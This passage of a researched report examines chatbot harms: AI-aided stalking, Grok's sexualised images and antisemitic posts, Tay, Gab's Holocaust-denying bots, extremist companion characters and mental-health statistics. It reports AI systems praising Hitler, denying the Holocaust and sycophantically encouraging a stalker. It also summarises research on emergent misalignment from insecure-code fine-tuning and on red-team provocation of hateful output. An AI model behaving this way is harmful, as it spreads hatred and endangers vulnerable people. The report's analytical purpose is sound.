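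She received dozens of distressing texts, emails and calls from strangers, some of whom threatened to send the fake pictures to her colleagues or students unless she produced real ones. But Florence had also posted her address, phone number and driving licence on websites, and the statement attributes the threats to those posts. The court documents do not say that anyone went to her home because of a chatbot, and nobody can tell how much the chatbots added to the harassment.

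Florence, who had been in custody since September 2024, pleaded guilty in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking and one count of possessing child sexual abuse images. That July a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison and ten years of supervised release. Prosecutors could treat the chatbots as one more method of cyberstalking, so they did not need a special law on AI.

### Brett Dadig and ChatGPT

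Dadig's podcast was largely about his search for a wife. Between May and November 2025 he turned up uninvited at women's homes and workplaces, posted their names and locations online, and talked about breaking their jaws and fingers. When gyms in one city banned him, he moved to another city. Two women got protection orders, and he violated both, according to *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania.

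A grand jury indicted him on 14 counts in December 2025. In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to 11, covering cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats. WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026) reported on 21 October that a judge had sentenced him to nearly four years in prison. The maximum was 55 years, but TribLive had reported that sentencing guidelines called for 41 to 51 months.

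What ChatGPT told him is less certain. Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says* quotes the indictment, which says Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend" on his podcast. He said it had urged him to keep podcasting because "haters" brought him attention and money, and had told him that God wanted him to build a platform. It also allegedly advised him to keep messaging women and to look for a wife in places such as gyms.

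ChatGPT does not tell Dadig to follow or threaten anyone in any of the quoted replies. The indictment alleges that he "viewed ChatGPT's responses as encouragement to continue his harassing behavior", which describes how he understood them. Advising a lonely man to go to a gym and talk to women is ordinary, but the same advice is dangerous if several gyms have banned him. The chat logs would show whether he had told ChatGPT about the bans and the court orders, but they are not public.

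Ward makes clear in *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* that the account of ChatGPT's encouragement comes from Dadig himself. He seems to have been boasting on the podcast rather than preparing a defence, which makes the account a little more believable, but he may have repeated only the replies he liked.

At the plea hearing, his lawyer offered another explanation, that Dadig, who has bipolar disorder, had been severely depressed for much of 2024 and then manic in 2025, with grandiose thinking. Both explanations could be true, since telling a manic man that God has a plan for him could reinforce his grandiose ideas. The illness could also account for his behaviour without ChatGPT. The public accounts of Dadig's conversations don't include dates that could be compared with his actions, as the dates of Chail's conversations with Sarai can be compared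 with his preparations.

Florence's chatbots put a woman in danger through their conversations with other people, whether or not the chatbots influenced Florence. In Dadig's case, ChatGPT talked only to him, and any harm it did depended on what he then decided to do. A less sycophantic model might have challenged Dadig, but it would not have protected the woman Florence impersonated.

### The claim that chatbots bully children

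In October 2025 Australia's education minister, Jason Clare, announced a national plan against school bullying and warned that chatbots, as well as people, were now bullying children. According to the Australian Department of Education's *Transcript* of a television interview, he said chatbots were "telling them they're losers, telling them to kill themselves", and that children overseas had killed themselves because a chatbot told them to. He attributed the warning to a briefing the previous day by Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, who heads Australia's online safety regulator.

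Clare did not name a case in the interview. He spoke to reporters of "stories overseas", and SBS's *AI 'supercharging' bullying, minister warns* cited as background an American lawsuit from October 2024, the month Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI. But her lawsuit and the Raine family's describe chatbots that were affectionate or sympathetic to the boys rather than humiliating. A filter for insults would miss a chatbot that tells a lonely teenager it understands him better than his family does.

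Complaints to eSafety about online bullying rose by 450% between 2019 and 2024, according to The Educator's *National action to tackle Australia’s cyberbullying crisis* (2025). That figure covers online bullying in general, and ChatGPT did not exist for most of the period, so it doesn't measure bullying with chatbots.

eSafety's published warnings are more about chatbots encouraging harm than about chatbots humiliating people. The regulator cautions in *New safety advisory warns unrestricted chatbots threaten child development* that conversations with chatbots may "encourage or reinforce harmful thoughts and behaviours". In March 2026 eSafety reported on four companion chatbots and found that none had meaningful age checks. Inman Grant said then that some companions had even encouraged self-harm and suicide.

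### A survey of 1,950 Australian children

Better evidence came later in 2026 from *Talking to machines*, a study for eSafety by Herbert, Lister and colleagues. They surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March. About four in five had used an AI assistant or companion, and the percentages below are shares of those users.

| What children said an AI tool had done | Share of users |
|---|---|
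| Tried to control them in some way | 13% |
| Said or shared hateful things about a group | 9% |
| Given them harmful advice | 6% |
| Been offensive, mean or bullying towards them | 6% |
| Shared real or AI-generated nude images with them | 4% |
| At least one harmful or inappropriate interaction | 20% |

The 6% who reported offensive, mean or bullying behaviour amount to roughly 90 children, or about one in 20 of everyone surveyed. So some children do experience what Clare described, at least in a mild form. But the category could include a single rude joke, or an insult from a character the child had asked to play a villain, whereas bullying normally means repeated cruelty. The figure also does not show how many children, if any, had a chatbot tell them to kill themselves.

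The researchers recruited the children through their parents from an online panel, not at random. They relied on what the children remembered and chose to report, and did not check chat logs. They found that sexually diverse teenagers were more likely than others to report harmful interactions. Among all users, 47% said an AI tool had at some point made them feel something negative, and 85% said one had made them feel something positive.

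These results cover how AI tools treated children. They do not include cases where classmates used AI to make fake pictures or messages about a child, so they do not measure how common AI-aided bullying is overall.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In the largest documented case of AI-aided harassment, in the winter of 2025 to 2026, users of the social network X had Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, alter photographs of women and children to undress or sexualise them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate included images of people in swimwear or underwear, and the group did not determine how many images showed real people who had not consented. In January 2026 X restricted the image feature to paying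 users and then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations.

### What automation changes for a victim

Florence's case shows how much abuse one person can produce with little automation. He spent years altering pictures and running accounts, and he did much of this before modern chatbots existed. Grok let people without his skills or persistence make a fake picture by typing a request.

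Florence made a fake profile of another victim that listed her home address and supposed sexual preferences. A chatbot can do more than such a profile or additional pictures, because it can answer a stranger's questions at any hour with no effort from the stalker. The stranger may then believe that the woman herself invited him, which could make him more dangerous than someone who knows he is harassing her.

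The victim cannot see these conversations. She can read a fake profile if she finds one, but she may learn about a chatbot only when strangers start to contact her, and she will not know what messages they received. One of Florence's victims became nervous about going to the grocery store in case someone there thought they had talked to her online. The woman he impersonated with chatbots had already deleted her real Twitter account because he kept linking it to obscene posts.

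Arresting the stalker does not remove what he has put online. Many of Florence's victims were still receiving threats and harassing messages from strangers when he went to prison. A chatbot could be worse than an old post because it would keep producing new messages until the platform deleted it.

### Reporting, takedown and limits on personas

Platforms respond inconsistently to reports of abuse. Florence created an account in one victim's name, and the website closed it because of its pictures. Twitter refused a request to remove an account impersonating another victim, and that account was still public in February 2025, five months after Florence's arrest. A victim impersonated on dozens of accounts may have to find and report each one.

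Children may not know that they can report a chatbot. In a survey by Herbert and colleagues, only 11% of users said that every AI tool they had used had a reporting option, and 52% were unsure. A prominent report button would be easy to add, but it would help only if someone read the reports.

The law is stronger on images than on conversations. The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler, the first person sentenced under the Act, received 15 years in September 2026. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, according to WHIO's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated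 obscene material learns punishment* (2026), so the length of his sentence shows little about the effect of the new law alone. The Act would cover Florence's fake nude pictures, but not a chatbot that gives out a woman's address.

Limits on personas would deal with that more directly. A platform could require consent before anyone creates a chatbot of a real person, but it would struggle to enforce this for private individuals, because they would not be on a list of famous names and many people share a name. Stopping characters from giving out street addresses and phone numbers would be easier, and few fictional companions need to do so. With that rule, Florence's chatbots might still have impersonated the woman, but they could not have told strangers where to find her. Someone running an open model on their own computer could avoid both rules, though they would have to attract strangers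 without the platform's audience.

A company can also report a user who reveals a plan to hurt someone. OpenAI reported Darren Zhou, a Florida man who used ChatGPT to plan the murder of his ex-girlfriend, according to CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia*. In August 2026 a court convicted him under a plea deal on charges that included cyberstalking and threats to kill or injure. Reports like this depend on the user saying something alarming. Dadig's quoted conversations, about God, fame and where to meet a wife, might not have alarmed anyone who didn't know about the women he was following.

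## Grok, Tay and chatbots built to be hateful

A hate bot attacks everyone in a group, unlike James Florence's chatbots, which put one woman in danger. Some hate bots are accidents. Microsoft and xAI both apologised after their chatbots praised Hitler. But the far-right social network Gab apparently instructed its chatbot to doubt the Holocaust.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Its first conversations were harmless, but within hours it was using slurs and denying the Holocaust, according to GNET (2024), a research network that studies extremism and technology. Twitter users had baited it, and Microsoft took it down within a day (Michigan Public, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*). Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for its "unintended offensive and hurtful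 tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

Tay learned from the messages people sent it, so hostile users could change how it answered everyone. It also repeated sentences on request, which produced some of its worst posts. Today's chatbots rarely learn during conversations, so one user's messages affect only that user's conversations unless the company later trains on them. This makes it harder for hostile users to change how a chatbot answers everyone else, but a chatbot that reads and answers public posts can still imitate hostile ones.

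### Grok's posts about Hitler

According to PolitiFact, X users can tag Grok in a post, and it usually replies publicly in under 450 characters. Musk wanted an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. In May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and engaged in Holocaust denial. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and then published the prompt.

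Musk later said he wanted Grok to be less politically correct, and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. Within days the published system prompt included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims that Grok could support. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted some of the posts, took the chatbot offline for a time and removed the instruction.

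Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI apologised late on 11 July. The company said an update had introduced outdated code, which for 16 hours "made @grok susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. In the statement, quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI also said that the underlying language model was not at fault and that the company had removed the code and reworked the system.

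xAI traced the behaviour to particular instructions in that code. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. Since a language model continues whatever text it is given, telling it to match the tone of a thread full of antisemitic posts is close to telling it to write another one.

The explanation is plausible, but it also suits xAI, because it attributes the episode to a coding accident when the company had set out days earlier to make Grok more provocative. An expert interviewed by Michigan Public thought xAI's changes had encouraged the toxic posts. xAI could test how much the instructions mattered by running the same model on the same threads with and without them.

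Grok 4, which xAI released the day after the posts, soon had two faults of its own. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) noted that xAI responded by adding a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis. The surname fault shows that a hateful answer can outlast the bug that caused it. People had shared and discussed the July posts so widely that Grok 4 found them and treated them as facts about itself.

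Governments reacted within days. Grok had also insulted Turkey's president, and prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation. Poland wrote to the European Commission, which said it took the matter extremely seriously and that EU law required X to assess and reduce such risks, according to Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026).

### Later failures

In November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reports that the post was still online two days later, with a million views. Grok later posted that the claim was wrong, PBS reports, but there is no way to know how many of the original readers saw the correction.

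Holocaust denial is a crime in France. DW reports that Paris prosecutors added the post to an investigation of X opened in January 2025 over suspected fraudulent data extraction. Police searched the company's Paris offices in February 2026. In May, investigating judges took over the case, and prosecutors asked them to place Musk and three of his companies under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). Musk had earlier called the investigation politically motivated.

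In March 2026, X users began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments. It responded with profane abuse of Islam and Hinduism and falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster, which killed 97 of them. Grok did not answer some requests, possibly because xAI had blocked certain words. X deleted the posts that journalists reported, according to Sky News' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*. British MPs questioned an X executive about the posts days later (Vibe 107.6).

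These failures probably had different causes. xAI's July explanation depends on old code that the company says it removed, so it cannot explain the Auschwitz post unless similar instructions remained. Grok wrote the vulgar posts in response to direct requests for abuse, which it could have refused. xAI fixed each fault after the public noticed it. Virginia's attorney general now argues in a lawsuit over Grok's sexualised images that weak safeguards were part of the product's design (Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

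### Narrow training that spreads

A model can also become hateful through training unrelated to hatred. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI discovered this by accident. They wanted to study a model that writes insecure code, which hackers can exploit.

The researchers collected 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the AI's answer contains a security flaw that neither the user nor the AI mentions. They then gave GPT-4o and other already trained models further training on this small, specialised dataset, a process called fine-tuning.

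Betley and colleagues then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for, what it thought about humans and AI, and what a bored person could do. Some answers praised the Nazis, called for AI to enslave humans or recommended something dangerous. They called this emergent misalignment because the training examples contained no such opinions.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. With the same training, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave malicious answers less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the question asked for code. Several open models also gave malicious answers after this training.

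These rates include every kind of malicious answer, so they do not measure how often the models expressed hatred of a group. The company AE Studio described a more direct test in an opinion piece reproduced by Bownds (2025). It asked GPT-4o more than 10,000 neutral questions about the futures it would prefer for different groups of people. The original model gave friendly answers about everyone. After training on insecure code, the model sometimes said it wanted a group eradicated, and its answers were extremely hostile to Jews more often than to any other group. AE Studio reportedly sells services in this field, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious.

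In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on four models. They also trained a second copy of each on secure code, to check whether any extra training would have the same effect. They asked each version each of eight questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-behaved answers.

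| Model | Before extra training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

For the two OpenAI models, the insecure code clearly caused the damage, since training on secure code caused none. Qwen3 lost 32.1 points after training on insecure code and 11.0 after training on secure code, so about a third of its decline may come from the extra training itself.

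### Why bad code leads to hateful answers

The leading explanation is that a language model learns many characters from its training text, including villains and bigots, and that post-training makes it behave like one particular character, a helpful assistant. An assistant that gives people flawed code without warning them resembles a malicious character more than a helpful one. Training on such examples may therefore strengthen the whole malicious character, including its opinions.

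Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested this idea at OpenAI by comparing GPT-4o's internal activity before and after harmful training. The method had four steps:

1. **Separate the activity into features.** A tool called a sparse autoencoder divided it into about 2.1 million features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text.
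2. **Find what changed.** The researchers picked out 1,000 features whose activity had increased after the harmful training.
3. **Turn each one up or down.** They added a multiple of the feature to the model's activity as it wrote, so that new activity = old activity + strength × feature. A negative strength weakens the feature.
4. **Read what the feature responds to.** They looked up the texts that activated it most strongly.

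One feature controlled the behaviour most strongly. It responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the damaged models behave better. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature directly.

Wang and colleagues trained models on incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and every subject caused more misalignment than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Quanta Magazine reports that when a team at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, the models gave malicious answers 40% of the time.

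The effect has limits. A model that Wang and colleagues had trained on insecure code behaved normally again after training on only 200 examples of good answers. Training on human-written text, rather than AI-generated examples, caused broad misalignment only when the model was already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models trained on bad advice mixed with ordinary conversations. Only one gave a significant share of malicious answers (18%). The ordinary conversations may have kept the other five from doing the same, although small models may be less susceptible anyway. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) notes that even an affected model misbehaves more on some questions than on others, so a short test can miss the problem.

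Emergent misalignment probably does not explain Grok's July posts, if xAI is right that its underlying model had not changed. Emergent misalignment is a bigger risk for companies that adapt someone else's model for a narrow purpose and then test only whether it does that job.

### GPT-4chan and Gab's chatbots

Some developers make hateful chatbots deliberately. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained an open model on more than 100 million posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racism. The new model, GPT-4chan, wrote in the style of the board. Kilcher then had bots post its output there without telling the other users. The bots made about 15,000 posts in one day and more than 30,000 in all.

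Some users became suspicious of an account that seemed to post at all hours, while others argued with it as if it were a person. Hugging Face, which hosted the model for download, blocked access to it, and hundreds of researchers signed a statement condemning the project. The project showed that one person could flood a forum with plausible hateful posts. It did not test whether the posts changed anyone's mind, and regular readers of that board had already seen plenty of similar material.

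Gab went further in January 2024 by offering hateful chatbots to the public as a product. Gilbert, in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*, counted 91 characters, among them Adolf Hitler and Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber. Gab labelled some characters as parodies, but not Hitler. The default chatbot, Arya, revealed instructions that told it, among other things, to oppose vaccines and to believe that the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated. Chatbots sometimes make up such instructions when users ask for them, but these matched how Gab's chatbots behaved.

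Downes quotes more answers from the same investigation, including one that called Holocaust victims actors and Arya's claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. A spokesperson for the Auschwitz Memorial said Gab was helping to spread Holocaust denial.

Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, presents this as freedom from censorship. He has written that unrestricted AI "starts talking about taboo truths". Far-right users have a similar saying, "Tay's Law", which holds that any sufficiently advanced AI will become a white supremacist (GNET). The history of these chatbots contradicts Tay's Law. Tay learned its abuse from users within hours, GPT-4chan imitated the forum it was trained on, and Arya was instructed to doubt the Holocaust. Most of the more capable models released since then reject such claims much more often than Grok does.

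The Combat Antisemitism Movement reports that Torba called Grok's July posts "glorious" and used them to advertise Gab's chatbot. Gab's AI also has an account on X, where it invites people to share controversial opinions, according to the Blue Square Alliance, which campaigns against antisemitism. People once had to visit Gab to use its chatbot, but the X account can reach people who were not looking for it.

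### Terrorists as companions

Companion apps let ordinary users create extremist characters. Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation until November 2026, tried several on Character.AI while posing as a member of the public. One, whose creator had described it as a senior Islamic State commander, praised the group and tried to recruit him. Hall also made an Osama bin Laden character, which readily professed extremist beliefs before he removed it.

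Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, calls this test crude but telling, and ran some of his own. A character based on Julius Evola, an Italian thinker who called himself a "superfascist", recommended an Australian neo-Nazi group as a place to start. Another, based on a far-right internet meme, avoided endorsing violence but praised a neo-Nazi movement. A third had a name resembling that of the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. It replied with nonsense about being a thermal camera from the future.

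None of these tests shows that a terrorist group built the characters. The Islamic State commander was probably a tasteless joke, and Allen found no evidence that committed extremists created the others. The creator's motive matters less to a lonely user who takes the character seriously, but it does matter for recruitment, because a joke character cannot put anyone in touch with a real organisation except by naming one, as the Evola character did.

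In his 2025 report to Parliament, Hall called radicalisation by chatbots the most difficult of the terrorism problems that AI raises, according to MLex's *GenAI will be exploited by terrorists, UK reviewer of terror legislation warns* (2025). He had written earlier that only people can commit terrorism offences, and that it is hard to say who is legally responsible for what a chatbot writes (LBC's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots* (2024)). He suggested a new offence of making or supplying a program designed to stir up hatred. This offence would fit Gab's Arya better than Grok, because prosecutors would have to show that the designer intended to stir up hatred.

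Character.AI has removed characters quickly when it had a strong reason to. It took down Disney's characters after Disney complained about copyright, while many based on real extremists stayed up. Those are harder to identify than Disney's, because a history teacher might also create a Hitler character, but a search for terrorists' names would find the most obvious ones.

### Scores for six models

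The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, tested six families of models between August and October 2025. Its *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) summarises more than 25,000 conversations on 37 topics, divided into anti-Jewish claims, anti-Zionist claims and extremism. The researchers asked the models survey questions and open questions, held longer conversations with them, and had them summarise documents and interpret images. People and AI models judged the answers.

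| Model | ADL score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude | 80 |
| ChatGPT | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | 49 |
| Llama | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

In one test, the researchers asked models to summarise an article denying the Holocaust and to write talking points supporting it. JNS reports that a model scored higher if it refused and explained why, and lower if it complied. A model could therefore lose points for an accurate summary that didn't criticise the article, so Grok's score does not mean that 79% of its answers were hateful. On average, the models scored lowest on document summaries and highest on survey questions.

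All six did better against old antisemitic claims, such as that Jews control the media, than against extremist material. ADL's choice of categories also affects the total scores. People disagree about when hostility to Zionism is antisemitic, and another organisation might score those answers differently.

The best newer models appear to be closer together on a broader benchmark. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* reports preliminary overall scores from early 2026 of 81 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 76 for GPT-5.5. These scores combine historical accuracy with support for human rights and democracy, so they are weak evidence about hatred in particular.

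### Provoked answers and ordinary use

One objection to tests like these is that researchers provoke the answers they then complain about, which is true of some tests. Saeed and colleagues (2024) tried to push models into antisemitic output, and succeeded 64% of the time with GPT-4o and never with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In ADL's *The Safety Divide*, researchers posed as malicious users and found open models easy to manipulate. Such results show how useful a model would be to someone who wants propaganda, but not how often other people encounter it.

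ADL says it designed its index to reflect average users rather than bad actors. But most people never ask for talking points in favour of Holocaust denial, so the index measures how models handle hateful material when it comes up, not how often it comes up.

There is less evidence of hateful output in ordinary use, and that output is usually milder. Gutman and Gilead (2026) asked a leading model to describe fictional characters, some of whom were identified as Jewish only by their names. The model rated those characters as more privileged, more dominant and less likeable. No user would report such an answer as hate speech, but small biases like this could affect far more people than a provoked rant. Some children in the Australian survey also reported hateful remarks from AI tools.

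The objection is also weaker for a chatbot that posts in public. Someone who provokes ChatGPT into a racist joke is usually the only person who reads it. On X, one user can request abuse of a religion, and followers of that religion who did nothing to provoke it may then see the answer in their feeds.

### What harm hate bots have done

Offence is the best-documented harm. A post denying the purpose of the gas chambers was viewed a million times. It insulted survivors and their families, among others, which is a harm even if no reader believed it. Liverpool football club tried to have Grok's Hillsborough post removed, and Manchester United reportedly complained about posts on the 1958 air crash that killed eight of its players. Grok's replies to people who objected described its abuse of Liverpool fans as football banter that did not meet the legal definition of hate speech.

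It is harder to say how many people felt intimidated. A chatbot can't follow a hateful post with an attack, so the post may be less frightening than the same words from a neighbour. But Grok's posts come from the official account of a large company, and people who trust Grok to check facts may take them more seriously than posts from an anonymous troll.

Hateful output may help normalise hatred among people who already share it, since Torba and the believers in Tay's Law treat a chatbot's racism as independent confirmation of their own. It is unclear whether such output makes anyone else more prejudiced. In the experiments described earlier, the people who came to believe more in a conspiracy theory had a whole conversation about it, whereas most people who saw Grok's posts read a few lines.

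There is little evidence that hate bots recruit or radicalise people. In December 2025 Allen knew of only one confirmed case of a chatbot contributing to someone's radicalisation towards political violence, that of Jaswant Singh Chail, plus a case still before the French courts. Chail's case is a doubtful example because he had his plan before he started using the chatbot, and the chatbot did not promote an ideology.

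Allen also lists attackers and plotters in Singapore, Israel, Finland and the United States who used AI for planning. These cases are evidence of assistance rather than persuasion, since people can hold extremist beliefs long before they ask a chatbot for help. The trust and safety specialists mentioned at the start of this report described extremists trying to recruit with persona bots, but their account doesn't show how often the attempts succeed.

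Cases may be lacking partly because a person normally has to find an extremist chatbot and choose to keep talking to it, which few people do unless they are already interested. Another reason is that these conversations are private. A recruiter's messages to a teenager may surface in a trial, but a chatbot's role would go unnoticed unless the police searched the teenager's account. Allen concludes that such chatbots are technically possible but not yet a widespread threat, which seems right, though they keep getting cheaper to make.

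### Chatbots that weaken conspiracy beliefs

Chatbots can also argue people out of false beliefs, including some that support hatred. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20% on average, relative to a control group that discussed something unrelated, and the effect lasted at least two months.

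The result matters for antisemitism, which depends heavily on conspiracy theories about banks, the media and the Holocaust. Unlike a general leaflet, the chatbot could respond to the particular facts each person cited. But Costello's later experiments showed that whether a chatbot weakens or strengthens belief in conspiracy theories depends largely on what its operator tells it to do.

A person may give up the conspiracy theory that Jews control the banks and still be prejudiced against Jews. The participants had also agreed to talk to a chatbot that might disagree with them. A person who uses Arya because it rejects the mainstream account of history has little reason to ask ChatGPT for a second opinion.

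## How common these harms are and how far chatbots cause them

Psychiatric Times (2025) found no systematic monitoring of harm from chatbots. The figures published since then count very different things: worrying messages, reports to a support group, news stories and notes in medical records.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. By early 2026 ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. If the percentages still held, 1.35 million people a week would show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 630,000 would show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, with some people in both groups.

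These estimates are based on what users wrote and don't measure ChatGPT's effect on them, so someone it talked out of a crisis counts the same as someone it made worse. Such conversations are also rare enough that small detection errors could change the estimates a lot, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. If its tools wrongly flagged just 4 users in every 10,000, false alarms would make up more than half of the 0.07%. Missed cases would instead lower the estimate.

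OpenAI warned that the numbers might change materially as its methods improved, but it does not seem to have replaced them. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, a November 2026 study of people who turn to chatbots with suicidal thoughts or other mental health problems, still relied on the 0.15% figure.

### The 185 reports

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* analyses accounts submitted through a form on the website of the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots harmed them. Between August 2025 and February 2026, 95 people wrote usable accounts about themselves and 90 wrote about someone else, usually a relative or partner. Thirty-nine accounts described a hospital admission and 31 described a lost job. Four of the second-hand accounts described a suicide.

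Clinical raters found that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102 accounts with clear delusions. The true share may be higher, because the form for relatives and friends had no question about how the chatbot had replied. The researchers treat the accounts only as an early warning signal.

### Medical records in Denmark and Tennessee

Professor Søren Dinesen Østergaard's team searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the team found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their mental health worse. Eleven of these cases mainly involved delusions, and others involved suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The team also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, such as for company when they were lonely.

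Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 whose psychosis seemed to have worsened with chatbot use, or 0.013%. The Danish team's rate was about five times as high, at 38 patients or 0.07%, but it covered many kinds of harm. The 11 Danish patients with delusions come to 0.02%, much closer to the Vanderbilt result.

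Bergson and colleagues say their estimate converges with OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. That comparison is weak because their estimate is a share of patients in mental health care over more than three years, which could resemble a share of one week's messages by coincidence.

Both searches could find only what staff had written down, and staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Østergaard believes his team saw "the tip of the iceberg". He also thinks such notes increased over time partly because staff became more aware of the issue. People who never saw a psychiatrist would not appear in either study.

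### News stories and incident lists

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) found 71 news articles about 36 cases. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles with a recorded outcome. The paper's summary calls these 61 articles "cases", but there were only 36 cases. Because the figures count articles, a death covered in five articles would count five times.

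Of the 45 articles for which Chung and colleagues recorded information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Someone who becomes deluded, recovers and doesn't sue is unlikely to make the news. More than half of the articles gave no information about the person's psychiatric history, and only four of the 71 mentioned another possible explanation for what happened.

Lists of incidents can inflate the numbers further by counting research and commentary as cases. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists the Danish study as an incident. It states that chatbot use "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides", although the Danish researchers said they had not shown a direct causal link. In the table of cases in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric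 Risk*, Case 21 is an expert commentary and Case 22 is a review of other research.

The collections also overlap. The Human Line Project, a support group that had documented almost 300 cases according to Chandra and colleagues, supplied the 185 accounts and some of the 19 users' chat logs. Journalists had already covered some of those 19 users. Adding the totals would count some people two or three times, and outsiders cannot easily find the duplicates because the group removed names.

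### The base-rate problem

Even if chatbots had no effect on suicide, many of their users would die by suicide. The world average is roughly 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. For a billion users, that gives:

1,000,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 90,000 deaths a year

That is almost 250 a day. Many of those people would have used a chatbot in their last week, and some would have told it how they felt. The actual number of deaths depends on users' ages and countries, but a list of a few dozen cannot show that chatbots have increased it. The messages can still show that a chatbot encouraged someone, which is a process harm whether or not chatbots have increased the number of deaths.

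Normal-looking suicide statistics do not prove that chatbots are safe, either. If users otherwise died by suicide at the worldwide average rate and chatbots raised their risk by 3%, 2,700 more people would die each year. That would add less than 0.4% to the roughly 740,000 annual suicides worldwide.

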